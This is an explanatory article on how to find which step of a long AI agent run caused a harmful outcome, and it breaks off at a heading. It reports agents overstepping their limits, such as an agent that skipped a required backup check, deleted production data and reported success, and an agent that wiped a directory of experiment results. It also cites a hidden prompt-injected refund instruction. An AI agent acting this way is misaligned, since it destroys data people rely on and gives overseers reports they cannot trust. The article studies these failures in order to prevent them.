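# Locating the responsible step when a long AI agent run ends in harm

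## Long agent runs, harmful outcomes and the question of which step to blame

Failure attribution means finding which part of an AI agent's activity is responsible for a bad result. An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human help, for instance running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. One job may take hundreds of actions. When the job ends in a deleted database or a payment to the wrong person, somebody has to work back through those actions to find where things went wrong. Programmers have always done something similar with ordinary software, but attribution for agents is a young subject. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) dates the field's active period to 2025 and 2026.

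### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. The model cannot delete a file by itself. The software around it, which developers call scaffolding, gives it instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a bank account. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies the tool and what to do with it. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing again. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop that can go on for dozens or hundreds of steps.

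A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent saw, what it did and what came back during a run. A step is one decision and its result. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, split each step into a thought (the reasoning the model writes before it acts), an action and an observation (the tool's reply). In the 2,518 trajectories they studied, software repair tasks took 28 steps on average and computer terminal tasks took 33. The longest runs reached 200 steps.

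The model's written thoughts are useful evidence, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) warn in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these thoughts do not always match the reasoning that produced the output. The paper also refers to an agent's "cognitive errors" without assuming that the agent has anything like a human mind. Words such as "decide" and "mistake" likewise describe behaviour here.

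### An invented case: the deleted volume

The following case is invented but plausible, because Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported a real deletion that took nine seconds.

A company asks an agent to free disk space on a test server, where staff try out software before customers use it. The server shares its storage with the production system, which customers depend on. The storage is divided into volumes, which behave like separate disks. The company's runbook (its written procedure for such jobs) requires a backup check before anyone deletes a volume.

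1. The agent reads the ticket, the written request for the job.
2. It lists the volumes and mistakes a production volume for a test volume.
3. It writes a plan: delete that volume, then report back.
4. It skips the backup check. The check would have exposed the mistake, because it would have turned up live customer data with no usable copy elsewhere.
5. It deletes the volume.
6. It reports success.

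Customer data are lost for good. Which step is responsible?

The deletion at step 5 did the damage, and anyone who searches the record for "delete" will find it first. But by then the agent was only carrying out its plan from step 3, which would have been sensible if the volume had held test data. The plan relied on the misreading at step 2, which did no harm by itself, and the agent could still have noticed later that the volume was in use. At step 4, the agent broke an explicit rule by skipping a check that had a good chance of catching the mistake. But if the reading at step 2 had been correct, skipping the check would have done no harm, and probably nobody would have noticed.

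### Why the same agent may decide differently

It would help to know whether the agent was bound to misread the volume list or did so by chance. One trajectory cannot show which, because the agent may well act differently if it is run again from the same ticket.

The reason lies in how a language model picks its words. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software then draws one, more or less as if rolling weighted dice. Over a whole step, this amounts to a probability for each possible action. Researchers call the rule that turns what the agent sees into these probabilities its policy, and write it π. In the notation that Shah uses, the action at step *k* is a draw from the policy given the state at that step:

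*a*ₖ ~ π(· | *s*ₖ)

Here *s*ₖ is the agent's full context: its instructions, tool descriptions and the history of the run so far. The dot stands for all the actions it could take. At step 2 of the invented case, π might give the correct reading of the volume list a 90% or a 10% chance, and the recorded run would look the same.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same request can produce different answers. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues gave one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in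 "New York City". The answers varied because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen.

Each word an agent writes becomes part of the history that every later step reads, so one different word can change the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories of agents repairing software. They found that repeated runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Outcomes also varied between runs. One agent solved about 34% of the tasks on an average attempt, but over five attempts it solved 53% at least once and only 16% every time.

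That agent ran on a fairly small model, but the best systems seem only modestly steadier so far. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, some as recent as mid-2026, five times on each task. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Averaged over tasks, the scores were low for every model. Adjusting the temperature is not much of a remedy either, since the reasoning models in the study did not let users set it.

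### How errors travel

An ordinary program often stops at the point of failure and prints an error message, but an agent tends to carry on. Huo and colleagues give the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after the agent has built many other decisions on it.

The agent's own working material carries the error forward. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse early products, such as a table, a half-finished edit or a guess about the cause of a bug, as if they were correct. The result can be consistent throughout and still wrong. In step 3 of the invented case, for example, once the plan lists the production volume as test data, nothing in the plan gives the agent a reason to check again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that errors can also pass between agents that work together.

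Rahman and colleagues measured how often agents made a mistake right after a correct step and right after a wrong one, using software repair and terminal runs whose steps human annotators had marked as correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% of the time in terminal work. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time, respectively. I would not attribute the whole increase to one error causing another, since a hard task or a weak agent will also produce clusters of mistakes.

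Still, the pattern fits what happened later in those runs. Among runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent never acknowledged the mistake.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. In software repair, agents solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, because they could see from a failing test that something was wrong. In terminal work, where feedback is poorer, they solved the task in 19% of such runs. A deletion command that works as intended returns no error, so the agent in the invented case gets no such signal at step 5.

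The trouble also often begins before the visible harmful act. Shah describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a polite confirmation. Shah argues that it is a mistake to blame the step that called the refund tool, because that call only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger sample, where they had language models sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. Only 35% of the faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were new, compared with 69% of the faults in reasoning. These percentages are approximate because two models did not always agree on the sorting.

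The end of a run doesn't reveal much either. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, just as the success report at step 6 would look correct to a manager who read nothing else.

In the same study, annotators found no single turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task. Those failures built up gradually, so "which step?" may be the wrong question to ask about them, or at least may have no single-step answer.

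### Failed tasks and harmful outcomes

So far "failure" has covered both task failures and harmful outcomes. A task failure is a wrong or missing result, such as a bug the agent was supposed to fix but didn't. A harmful outcome is damage to someone. Ezell and colleagues use the word "incident" for an event in which the use of an agent leads to harm, directly or indirectly. They cite an OECD definition that includes injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

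Task failure and harm can each occur without the other. An agent that gives up on the disk-space ticket at step 1 has failed its task without hurting anyone. The agent in the invented case freed space, since the test server and the production system share their storage, so a check that measured only free space would count its run as a success despite the harm.

Rahman and colleagues found a real run much like this. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with automatic grading, recorded the task as solved. The researchers' safety audit of some 2,500 runs flagged 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. The count is small, and it depends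 on language models whose judgements differed more on safety than on anything else. Still, the findings show that a run can receive a passing grade even when the agent has done permanent damage.

Rule violations are far more common than that, at least in one setting. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on a simulated customer-service benchmark and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a hidden violation, such as a false statement about company policy or an action the rules did not allow. Violations don't always cause harm. Step 4 of the invented case is a violation, but on most days, with a real test volume, it would have had no consequences.

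Most benchmarks grade whether an agent completed its task, and this affects almost everything researchers know about attribution. Rabanser and colleagues criticize these scores for treating a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files alike. A method that finds the step that made an agent fail a test may also find the step that destroyed a customer's data, but someone has to show that it does. The stakes are higher than with a chatbot because an agent has usually acted by the time anyone looks, while a person can read a chatbot's text before acting on it.

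### Who wants to know

People with different jobs ask which step was responsible for the harm, and an answer that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

Shah writes from the position of a developer, who has the full record and wants to find the responsible step in order to decide what to fix. The fix need not be made where the trouble started. In the invented case, the developer could alter the scaffolding so that it refuses every deletion until a backup check has run. That would have saved the data, but the agent would still be just as likely to misread a volume list. A wrong guess is also easy to recover from, because the developer can try another fix if the first doesn't work.

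An investigator wants to prevent a recurrence, including at other companies and with other agents. Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's habits to one person's mistake. On that view, the inquiry starts with the misreading at step 2. The investigator would ask whether the two volumes had similar names and why an agent on a test job could delete production storage. The investigator also cares how often the agent would skip the check, since an agent that habitually skips it will sooner or later encounter another mislabelled volume. The investigators of the agent incidents of 2026 faced similar questions.

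A regulator or a court wants to know which person or organisation answers for the loss. The candidates include the company that trained the model, the firm that wrote the scaffolding and the business that gave the agent its access. The step still matters because it connects the loss to somebody's choices. If the responsible step is the skipped check, attention turns to whoever could have made the check compulsory. If it is the misreading, attention may turn to the model's maker or to whoever named the volumes. Regulators and courts often start with less of the record than the developer has. Ezell and colleagues note that when incident reports stay inside a company, outsiders can neither analyse them nor hold the developer to account. Regulators and courts also cannot treat a wrong answer as a failed first attempt, because by then the wrong party may already have paid for the loss.

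## Rival definitions of the responsible step

Identifying the responsible step requires a definition of what makes a step responsible. Researchers have proposed several, and they give different answers even for a run as short as the one in which the volume was deleted.

### The earliest decisive error

Many benchmarks and methods use a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns on one task. Three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each run.

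Write τ for the trajectory and *Z*(τ) for its outcome, where 1 means failure and 0 means success. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step *t*. Keep everything before *t*, replace the action at *t* with a correct one, and call the new trajectory τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

or in words, if the correction turns failure into success. A run may contain several decisive errors, in which case Zhang and colleagues take the earliest.

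If losing customer data counts as failure, the responsible step for the deleted volume is step 2. A better plan at step 3, a backup check at step 4 or a refusal to delete at step 5 would also have saved the data, but those corrections come later.

The formula relies on an unusual assumption about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", so the agent does everything right after step *t* instead of carrying on in its own way. With a flawless continuation, almost any early change rescues the run. Taken literally, the formula would count even a misspelled search that the agent fixed one step later as a decisive error, because correcting it also corrects everything that follows.

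Step 1 is ruled out only because nobody considers reading the ticket a mistake. Somebody has to judge whether a step is a mistake before the formula can be applied, and that is often hard. The three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and discussed these cases until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues concede that the severity of a mistake can be subjective.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreements among their experts. Three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Their views differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code. Because the experts could mark any number of steps, they had more room to differ than if each had picked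 only one. Still, it is hard to see how they could have agreed on the mistake without agreeing on what a good run would look like.

A flawless continuation also can't be tested, because no actual agent produces it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers define a cause by what would happen if it were changed, yet several methods never make the change. In AgentLocate, for instance, a language model reads the transcript and estimates whether a correction would have worked.

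Other researchers run the continuation instead of assuming it is flawless. *HPFA* (2026) keeps the steps before the correction fixed and has the model generate everything after it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) do something similar with agents in a simulated back office, and they add a control. They replace one action, let the same agent continue five times, and count the successes. Then they restore the original action and let the agent continue another five times. If the agent succeeds four times with the new action and once with the original, the correction gets credit for raising the success rate by 60 percentage points, not 80, because the agent sometimes recovers without help.

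Canale and Soulis's score measures whether a repair works, and they state that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. In the deleted-volume case, a backup check just before the deletion might work as well as a correct reading at step 2.

### Four other candidates

The simplest alternative is the last harmful act, here the deletion at step 5. This is often a poor choice for task failures, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the final symptom of a failure from the decisive step. The last act matters more when the outcome is harm, because a safeguard could still have stopped the damage at that point.

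The other candidates depend on how likely the bad outcome was at each point. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write *V*(*h*ₜ) for the probability that an agent will succeed if it continues from its history up to step *t*. The loss at step *t* is

*V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ)

and their decisive step is the one with the largest loss. (They use the word "decisive" differently from Zhang and colleagues.) Over a failed run the losses add up to the chance of success that the agent had at the start, so each step can receive a share of the responsibility. A step that improves the agent's prospects gets a negative share. For harm, the equivalent is the step that raises the chance of harm most.

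*Before the Fall* introduces a different measure, the minimal failing prefix. A prefix is the beginning of a run up to some step, and the minimal failing prefix is the shortest one after which failure is much more likely than it was at the start.

Shah's point of commitment is the last step at which having the agent decide again still measurably lowers the chance of the bad outcome. After that step, the agent nearly always reaches the same outcome.

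To compare these definitions, suppose that the agent in the invented case misreads the volume list 10% of the time, that only the backup check can expose the misreading, and that without the check the agent always deletes the volume. Suppose also that two such agents produce the same recorded run, but the careful one skips the check 10% of the time and the careless one skips it 90% of the time.

The chance of harm for the careful agent is 1% at the start, 10% after the misreading and 100% after the skipped check. For the careless agent, it is 9%, 90% and 100%.

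| Definition | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Last harmful act | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| Largest rise in the chance of harm | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| End of the shortest prefix after which harm is more likely than not | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| Point of commitment | Step 4 | Step 4 |

The two records are identical, but the step with the largest rise differs. The careful agent rarely skips the check, so when it does, at step 4, that step accounts for 91% of the total rise. The careless agent was almost certain to lose the data once it had misread the list at step 2, so that step accounts for 89%. No one could discover this difference from the transcript alone. Because the result depends on the particular agent, it might also change after a model update.

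The largest rise and the shortest prefix pick out the same step here because most of the increase in the chance of harm happens at that step. If the chance of harm had risen gradually over thirty steps, the shortest prefix would end at the step where that chance passed the chosen threshold, even if the largest single rise came later.

The point of commitment is step 4 for both agents, but an investigator could easily miss this for the careless one. Rerunning step 4 lowers that agent's chance of harm only from 100% to 90%. If the investigator reran the step five times, all five runs would end in deletion 59% of the time, and the point of commitment would then appear to be step 2.

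Some failures have no such point because the agent would nearly always fail from the start. *Before the Fall* covers 25 natural failures of small models using simulated tools. Thirteen had a failing prefix somewhere after the start, five were likely to fail from the beginning, and seven gave unstable results when the researchers replayed them.

### How often the definitions agree in real runs

Shen and colleagues compared two of these definitions on 47 failed software repairs by an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They restarted the agent from many points in each run, 15,576 times in all, to find where its chance of success fell. They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake. The models marked 162 steps. Seven of these coincided with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, and at 107 the measured chance did not fall.

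People reading the log of a run notice a mistake when the agent states it or acts on it, but the chance of success often drops earlier, when the agent adopts the wrong idea. In one run, an ordinary file search at step 6 turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program. Most readers would think the search harmless, but the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before it and in none of the 32 from after it.

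The figure of seven probably overstates the disagreement, because the largest loss is hard to locate. In simulations based on the measured runs, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. Most of the comparisons at marked steps used 16 restarts on each side, so they could miss small losses. They should usually have detected larger ones, but only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested this way had a loss of 20 percentage points or more. So a benchmark label for the first mistake is weak evidence about where an agent's prospects changed. All of these runs were failed tasks, and nobody has made the same comparison on this scale for runs that ended in harm.

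### Actual causation

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have long argued about what makes one particular event a cause of another. They call this actual causation, to distinguish it from the general causation described in claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Courts use it widely, and Zhang and colleagues' definition is a version of it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of debate have cast doubt on whether any simple analysis of this kind is adequate.

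The best-known problem with the but-for test arises when two causes would each have been enough. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest where an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so the test counts neither as a cause.

The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose two reviewers look at each deletion request, one approval is enough, and both wrongly approve deleting the production volume. Each reviewer can truthfully say that the deletion would have gone ahead without their approval.

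In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl repair the test by allowing other facts to change. If the second reviewer had refused, the deletion would have depended on the first reviewer's approval, so that approval counts as a cause. The second reviewer's approval counts as a cause for the same reason.

The repair needs limits, or it would count events that had no effect as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If we could imagine that Suzy never threw, Billy's throw would count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl rule this out by requiring that the outcome still occur when we restore facts about what actually happened. Billy's throw fails this test because, once we restore the fact that his rock never hit the bottle, the bottle doesn't break.

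Halpern concludes from this that the description of a case must include something that differs depending on which event was the real cause. If two agents order the deletion of the same volume, for example, an investigator needs a record of whose order the storage system carried out.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises the repair that Halpern devised with Pearl. In the revised version, a test for causation may hold other facts as they were but may not change them. Under that version the two approvals together are a cause, and each alone is only part of one. Halpern also writes that there is no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one.

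Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the original idea into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the case of the two reviewers, one other approval has to change, so each reviewer gets 1/2. If the company had required both approvals, *k* would be 0 and each would get 1, although both reviewers did exactly the same thing.

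These numbers need not add up to one, so they are not shares. Shapley values, another way to divide responsibility, do add up to the total effect. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. Basing penalties on it would be risky, though. If any one of ten careless reviewers could let a deletion through, each would get only 1/10, so a company could lower everyone's number by hiring more of them.

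The measure has limited use for a single agent. In the deleted-volume case, either a correct reading or the backup check would have prevented the loss. Both mistakes therefore get a degree of 1, and the theory gives no reason to prefer step 2 to step 4.

Halpern's models also don't match the way agents work. They are deterministic and treat chance as part of the background, so "Would the data have survived?" has a yes-or-no answer. For an agent that draws its actions at random, reruns give only a frequency, such as the careful agent saving the data in 90% of new attempts from step 4. That is good evidence about the agent, but it cannot establish what would have happened on that one occasion.

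### Skipped checks

Step 4 raises a further difficulty because it is a check that the agent did not make. A real log would have no entry for it and would show the plan followed directly by the deletion. A method that has to choose a recorded step could only choose one of these neighbours, probably the deletion, because that is what the agent did when the check was due.

Halpern and Pearl's framework allows an omission to be a cause, but this can produce far too many causes. Halpern's 2014 paper describes a patient whose doctor forgets to treat him. If the doctor's omission is a cause of the continuing illness, then the omissions of the 99 other doctors in the hospital, who also didn't treat him, may be causes too. Halpern excludes them by considering what is normal. A doctor normally treats only the patients assigned to them, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

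In the case of the deleted volume, the runbook assigned the backup check to whoever deleted the volume and required nothing of the engineer at the next desk. Without such a rule, an investigator could think of many checks that the agent failed to make.

Halpern's idea of "normal" covers both what usually happens and what a rule or convention requires, and for agents these can conflict. If a careless agent skips a required check nine times out of ten, skipping is statistically normal for that agent, so judging by frequency would leave the omission off the list of causes. An investigator should judge omissions against the rule and report their frequency separately.

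### When the outcome is harm

The benchmark definition needs another change to cover harm. Its *Z* records only whether the task failed, so a harmful run that passed its test would have *Z*(τ) = 0 and would not count as a failure.

The obvious remedy is to add a second outcome, *H*, which is 1 if the run caused harm and 0 if it did not. This also changes what counts as a good replacement for the action at step *t*. To fix a failed task, the replacement has to lead to success, but to prevent harm, the agent can stop and ask a person, even if the disk stays full. Canale and Soulis's score would give no credit to a replacement that prevented a wrong refund but left the case unresolved, because their checker compares the final state with the exact result the task required.

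The replacement action should also be one that the rules and the agent's authority allowed. The agent could have saved the customer data by copying everything to an outside server without permission, but that wouldn't qualify. The replacement should also have been possible with what the agent knew and the tools it had. *DeFA* (2026) includes a test of this kind for task failures, in which a language model assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point.

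Even then, the harm version is easy to satisfy. An agent is nearly always allowed to stop, and stopping at any step before the deletion would have saved the data, so even accepting the ticket would count as a cause of the loss. The definition therefore also needs to require that the original action broke a rule or fell short of reasonable care, given what the agent could see. Skipping the check clearly meets this requirement, but the misreading may or may not, depending on how the volume list looked.

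### Cause, fault and accountability

That condition concerns fault, which is different from cause. An action is a cause if the outcome depended on it in one of the ways above, and it is at fault if it fell short of some standard. Accountability concerns which person or organisation has to answer for the result. Each can occur without the others. An agent that skips the check is at fault even if the volume really is a test volume and nobody is harmed. An agent misled by a wrong label may cause a loss without being at fault.

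Chockler and Halpern make part of this distinction precise by separating responsibility from blame. They define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

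An agent's knowledge can be represented by the information in its context, without any claim about whether it has a mind. Suppose the volume list left a 2% chance that the volume was in production. Deleting it would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss if it was in production, and there would be no loss otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.02. After the backup check, the same calculation would give a figure close to 1.

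Which figure is fair depends on which state of knowledge we use, and no experiment on the agent can settle that, because it depends on what we are entitled to expect. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known this and tested for it. The same argument applies against the low figure here, because the agent lacked the information only because it had skipped a check that the runbook required.

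The formula also leaves out intentions and available alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, and both matter for moral blame. It doesn't help decide who should be accountable either. The company's decisions about volume names and access were not steps in the trajectory, so none of the step definitions can identify them, even if the company is accountable for the loss.

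## Finding the step by reading the transcript

The simplest way to look for the responsible step is to read the transcript and decide where the run went wrong. Reading is slow, so researchers usually give the transcript to a language model, called a judge, and ask it to identify the step. This doesn't require rerunning the agent, so it works on any recorded run, including one that would be dangerous to repeat.

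### Who&When and its three protocols

Most researchers test their judges on Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition of the decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs, with 5 to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents that browse the web and handle files. The three experts who labelled the runs worked for about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run.

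Zhang and colleagues tried three protocols for showing a run to the judge. In the all-at-once protocol, the judge reads the whole transcript and then names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step protocol, it reads one step at a time, checks each for a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. In binary search, it chooses which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

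The table gives the percentage of runs in which GPT-4o named the labelled agent or step without having the correct answer to the task.

| Protocol | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

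On the short runs, random guessing found the step more often than any protocol did. On the long runs, two protocols beat chance, but accuracy fell almost to zero on runs longer than about 90 steps.

Reading the whole transcript at once gave the best results for identifying the agent and the worst for identifying the step. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that the whole conversation helps in judging an agent, but language models often have trouble picking one detail out of a long text. Naming the agent is also easier because the answer counts as correct whichever of the agent's turns the judge picked, and because the web browser agent made more of the decisive errors in the long runs than any other agent.

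On the long runs, the all-at-once judge's answer fell within five steps of the labelled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step judge. A step-by-step judge stops at the first suspicious step, before reading what followed. In the deleted-volume case, it would have to recognise the misreading at step 2 from the volume list alone, and a harmless slip at step 1 would have ended the search.

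Combining the protocols raised step accuracy on the long runs slightly, to 12.3%. The all-at-once judge first identified the responsible agent, and the step-by-step judge then checked only that agent's turns. The combined method used about 149,000 tokens per run, nearly nine times as many as reading the transcript once.

### What recent models score

The GPT-4o results are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent closed models on Who&When: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the long runs.

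These percentages come from small test sets, probably of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, since the scores are all multiples of 1/63 and 1/28 respectively. If so, GPT-5.6 Terra got 33 of the short runs right (52.4%) and Opus 4.8 got 11 of the long runs right (39.3%). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably consistent with a result, is 40% to 64% for Terra and 24% to 58% for Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the lowest score on the long runs with 7 right, it is 13% to 43%. The test therefore can't rank these five models, but all of them clearly do better than GPT-4o did.

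The step accuracy of about 14% that papers from 2026 still quote as if it described current judges is out of date. The exact figure is 14.2%, GPT-4o's average with the step-by-step protocol over four conditions (short and long runs, each with and without the correct answer). On short runs, the recent closed models identify the right step about three times as often as GPT-4o did without the answer.

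Other tests of recent models gave lower scores. In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, working step by step, found the labelled step in 32% of the short runs and 19% of the long ones. In *DeFA*, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max scored from 15% with the all-at-once protocol to 38% with binary search across all 184 runs. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

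In every test, the responsible step remains hard to find in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a set of 1,140 long failed runs with human labels, is far larger than Who&When. The best method tested on the full set found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, and the strongest competing method found it in 13.2%.

### Disagreement among experts and among judges

A judge's score also depends on the quality of the labels. Three experts reviewed 289 runs for In and colleagues. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause of the failure, all three marked only 16%, exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. A benchmark that accepts one step per run would reject many answers that a qualified person would defend.

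According to In and colleagues, earlier judges scored poorly largely because of this kind of benchmark. They asked each model to analyse a run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared the result with a ranking by expert votes. Their measure, nDCG, is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for a random ranking. Pooling the answers of models from different companies raised the best score on long runs to 0.50.

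The argument is only partly convincing. The models clearly do better than chance, but it is hard to tell whether 0.44 is good without a score for one expert measured against the other two. The disagreement among experts also doesn't make a judge's answer more useful to someone who has to decide what happened in a particular run.

Judges also disagree with one another. Shen and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the same 57 software repairs (47 failed, ten successful). GPT-5.5 and the older o3 gave the same answer for 21 of them, and GPT-5.5, o3 and GPT-6.1 Sol all agreed on only three. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52, but this is weak evidence that their answers were correct, because closely related models are likely to make the same errors.

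The judges could answer that a run contained no mistake, so the ten successful repairs tested for false alarms. The two GPT-6 models reported a mistake in eight of the ten. Claude Opus 5.5 reported none, and a human annotator reported one. GPT-5.5 and o3 more often made the opposite error, finding no mistake in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs, respectively.

Asking a model the same question again is not a good way to test whether its answer is right. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 of 20 runs, but only 3 of its 46 labels matched the step where the agent's measured chance of success fell most. o3 repeated its answer for only 5 of the 20 runs, so an investigator who asked it a second time might well get a different answer.

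### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs based on tasks from 26 benchmarks, some with images or video. To make each one, a program exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects an error. Because the original run succeeded from the same beginning, the injected step is a much more reliable label than an expert's opinion. The label could still be wrong, because an agent that succeeded once from that point might have failed on another attempt even without the injected error.

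Judges do much better on runs with a planted error than on those in Who&When. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, three recent models working step by step found the planted error in 60% to 64% of the text runs. With the same protocol, they found the labelled step in 30% to 32% of the short Who&When runs and 17% to 21% of the long ones. Length explains part of the difference. The runs with planted errors are shorter, so a random guess was right for 26% of them, compared with 16% of the short Who&When runs and 6% of the long ones.

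Planted errors probably don't resemble natural ones closely enough for these scores to carry over. A natural mistake is something the agent was likely to do in that situation, so it tends to fit what came before, whereas a planted mistake comes from outside. The planted error also follows opening steps that had led to success, so the run has a clear turning point. Many of the natural failures that Rahman and colleagues studied had no such point.

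Training results support this doubt. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on part of *Who&When Pro*, and it found 91% of the planted errors in the rest. A version trained on a separate collection reached only 45% on the short runs of Who&When and 33% on the long ones. The first classifier may have learned what this particular kind of planted error looks like, though the difference in run length also matters.

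Scores on *Who&When Pro* also vary widely with the test conditions. With the all-at-once protocol, Jin and colleagues measured 21% to 33%, while *DeFA* reports 68% to 72%. The two tests used different models and samples. The test with the higher scores also converted every answer to the benchmark's step numbers and accepted any of several correct answers where the benchmark allowed them. Because two tests of the same protocol differed by about 40 percentage points, an accuracy figure means little without the test conditions.

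### Judges that can investigate

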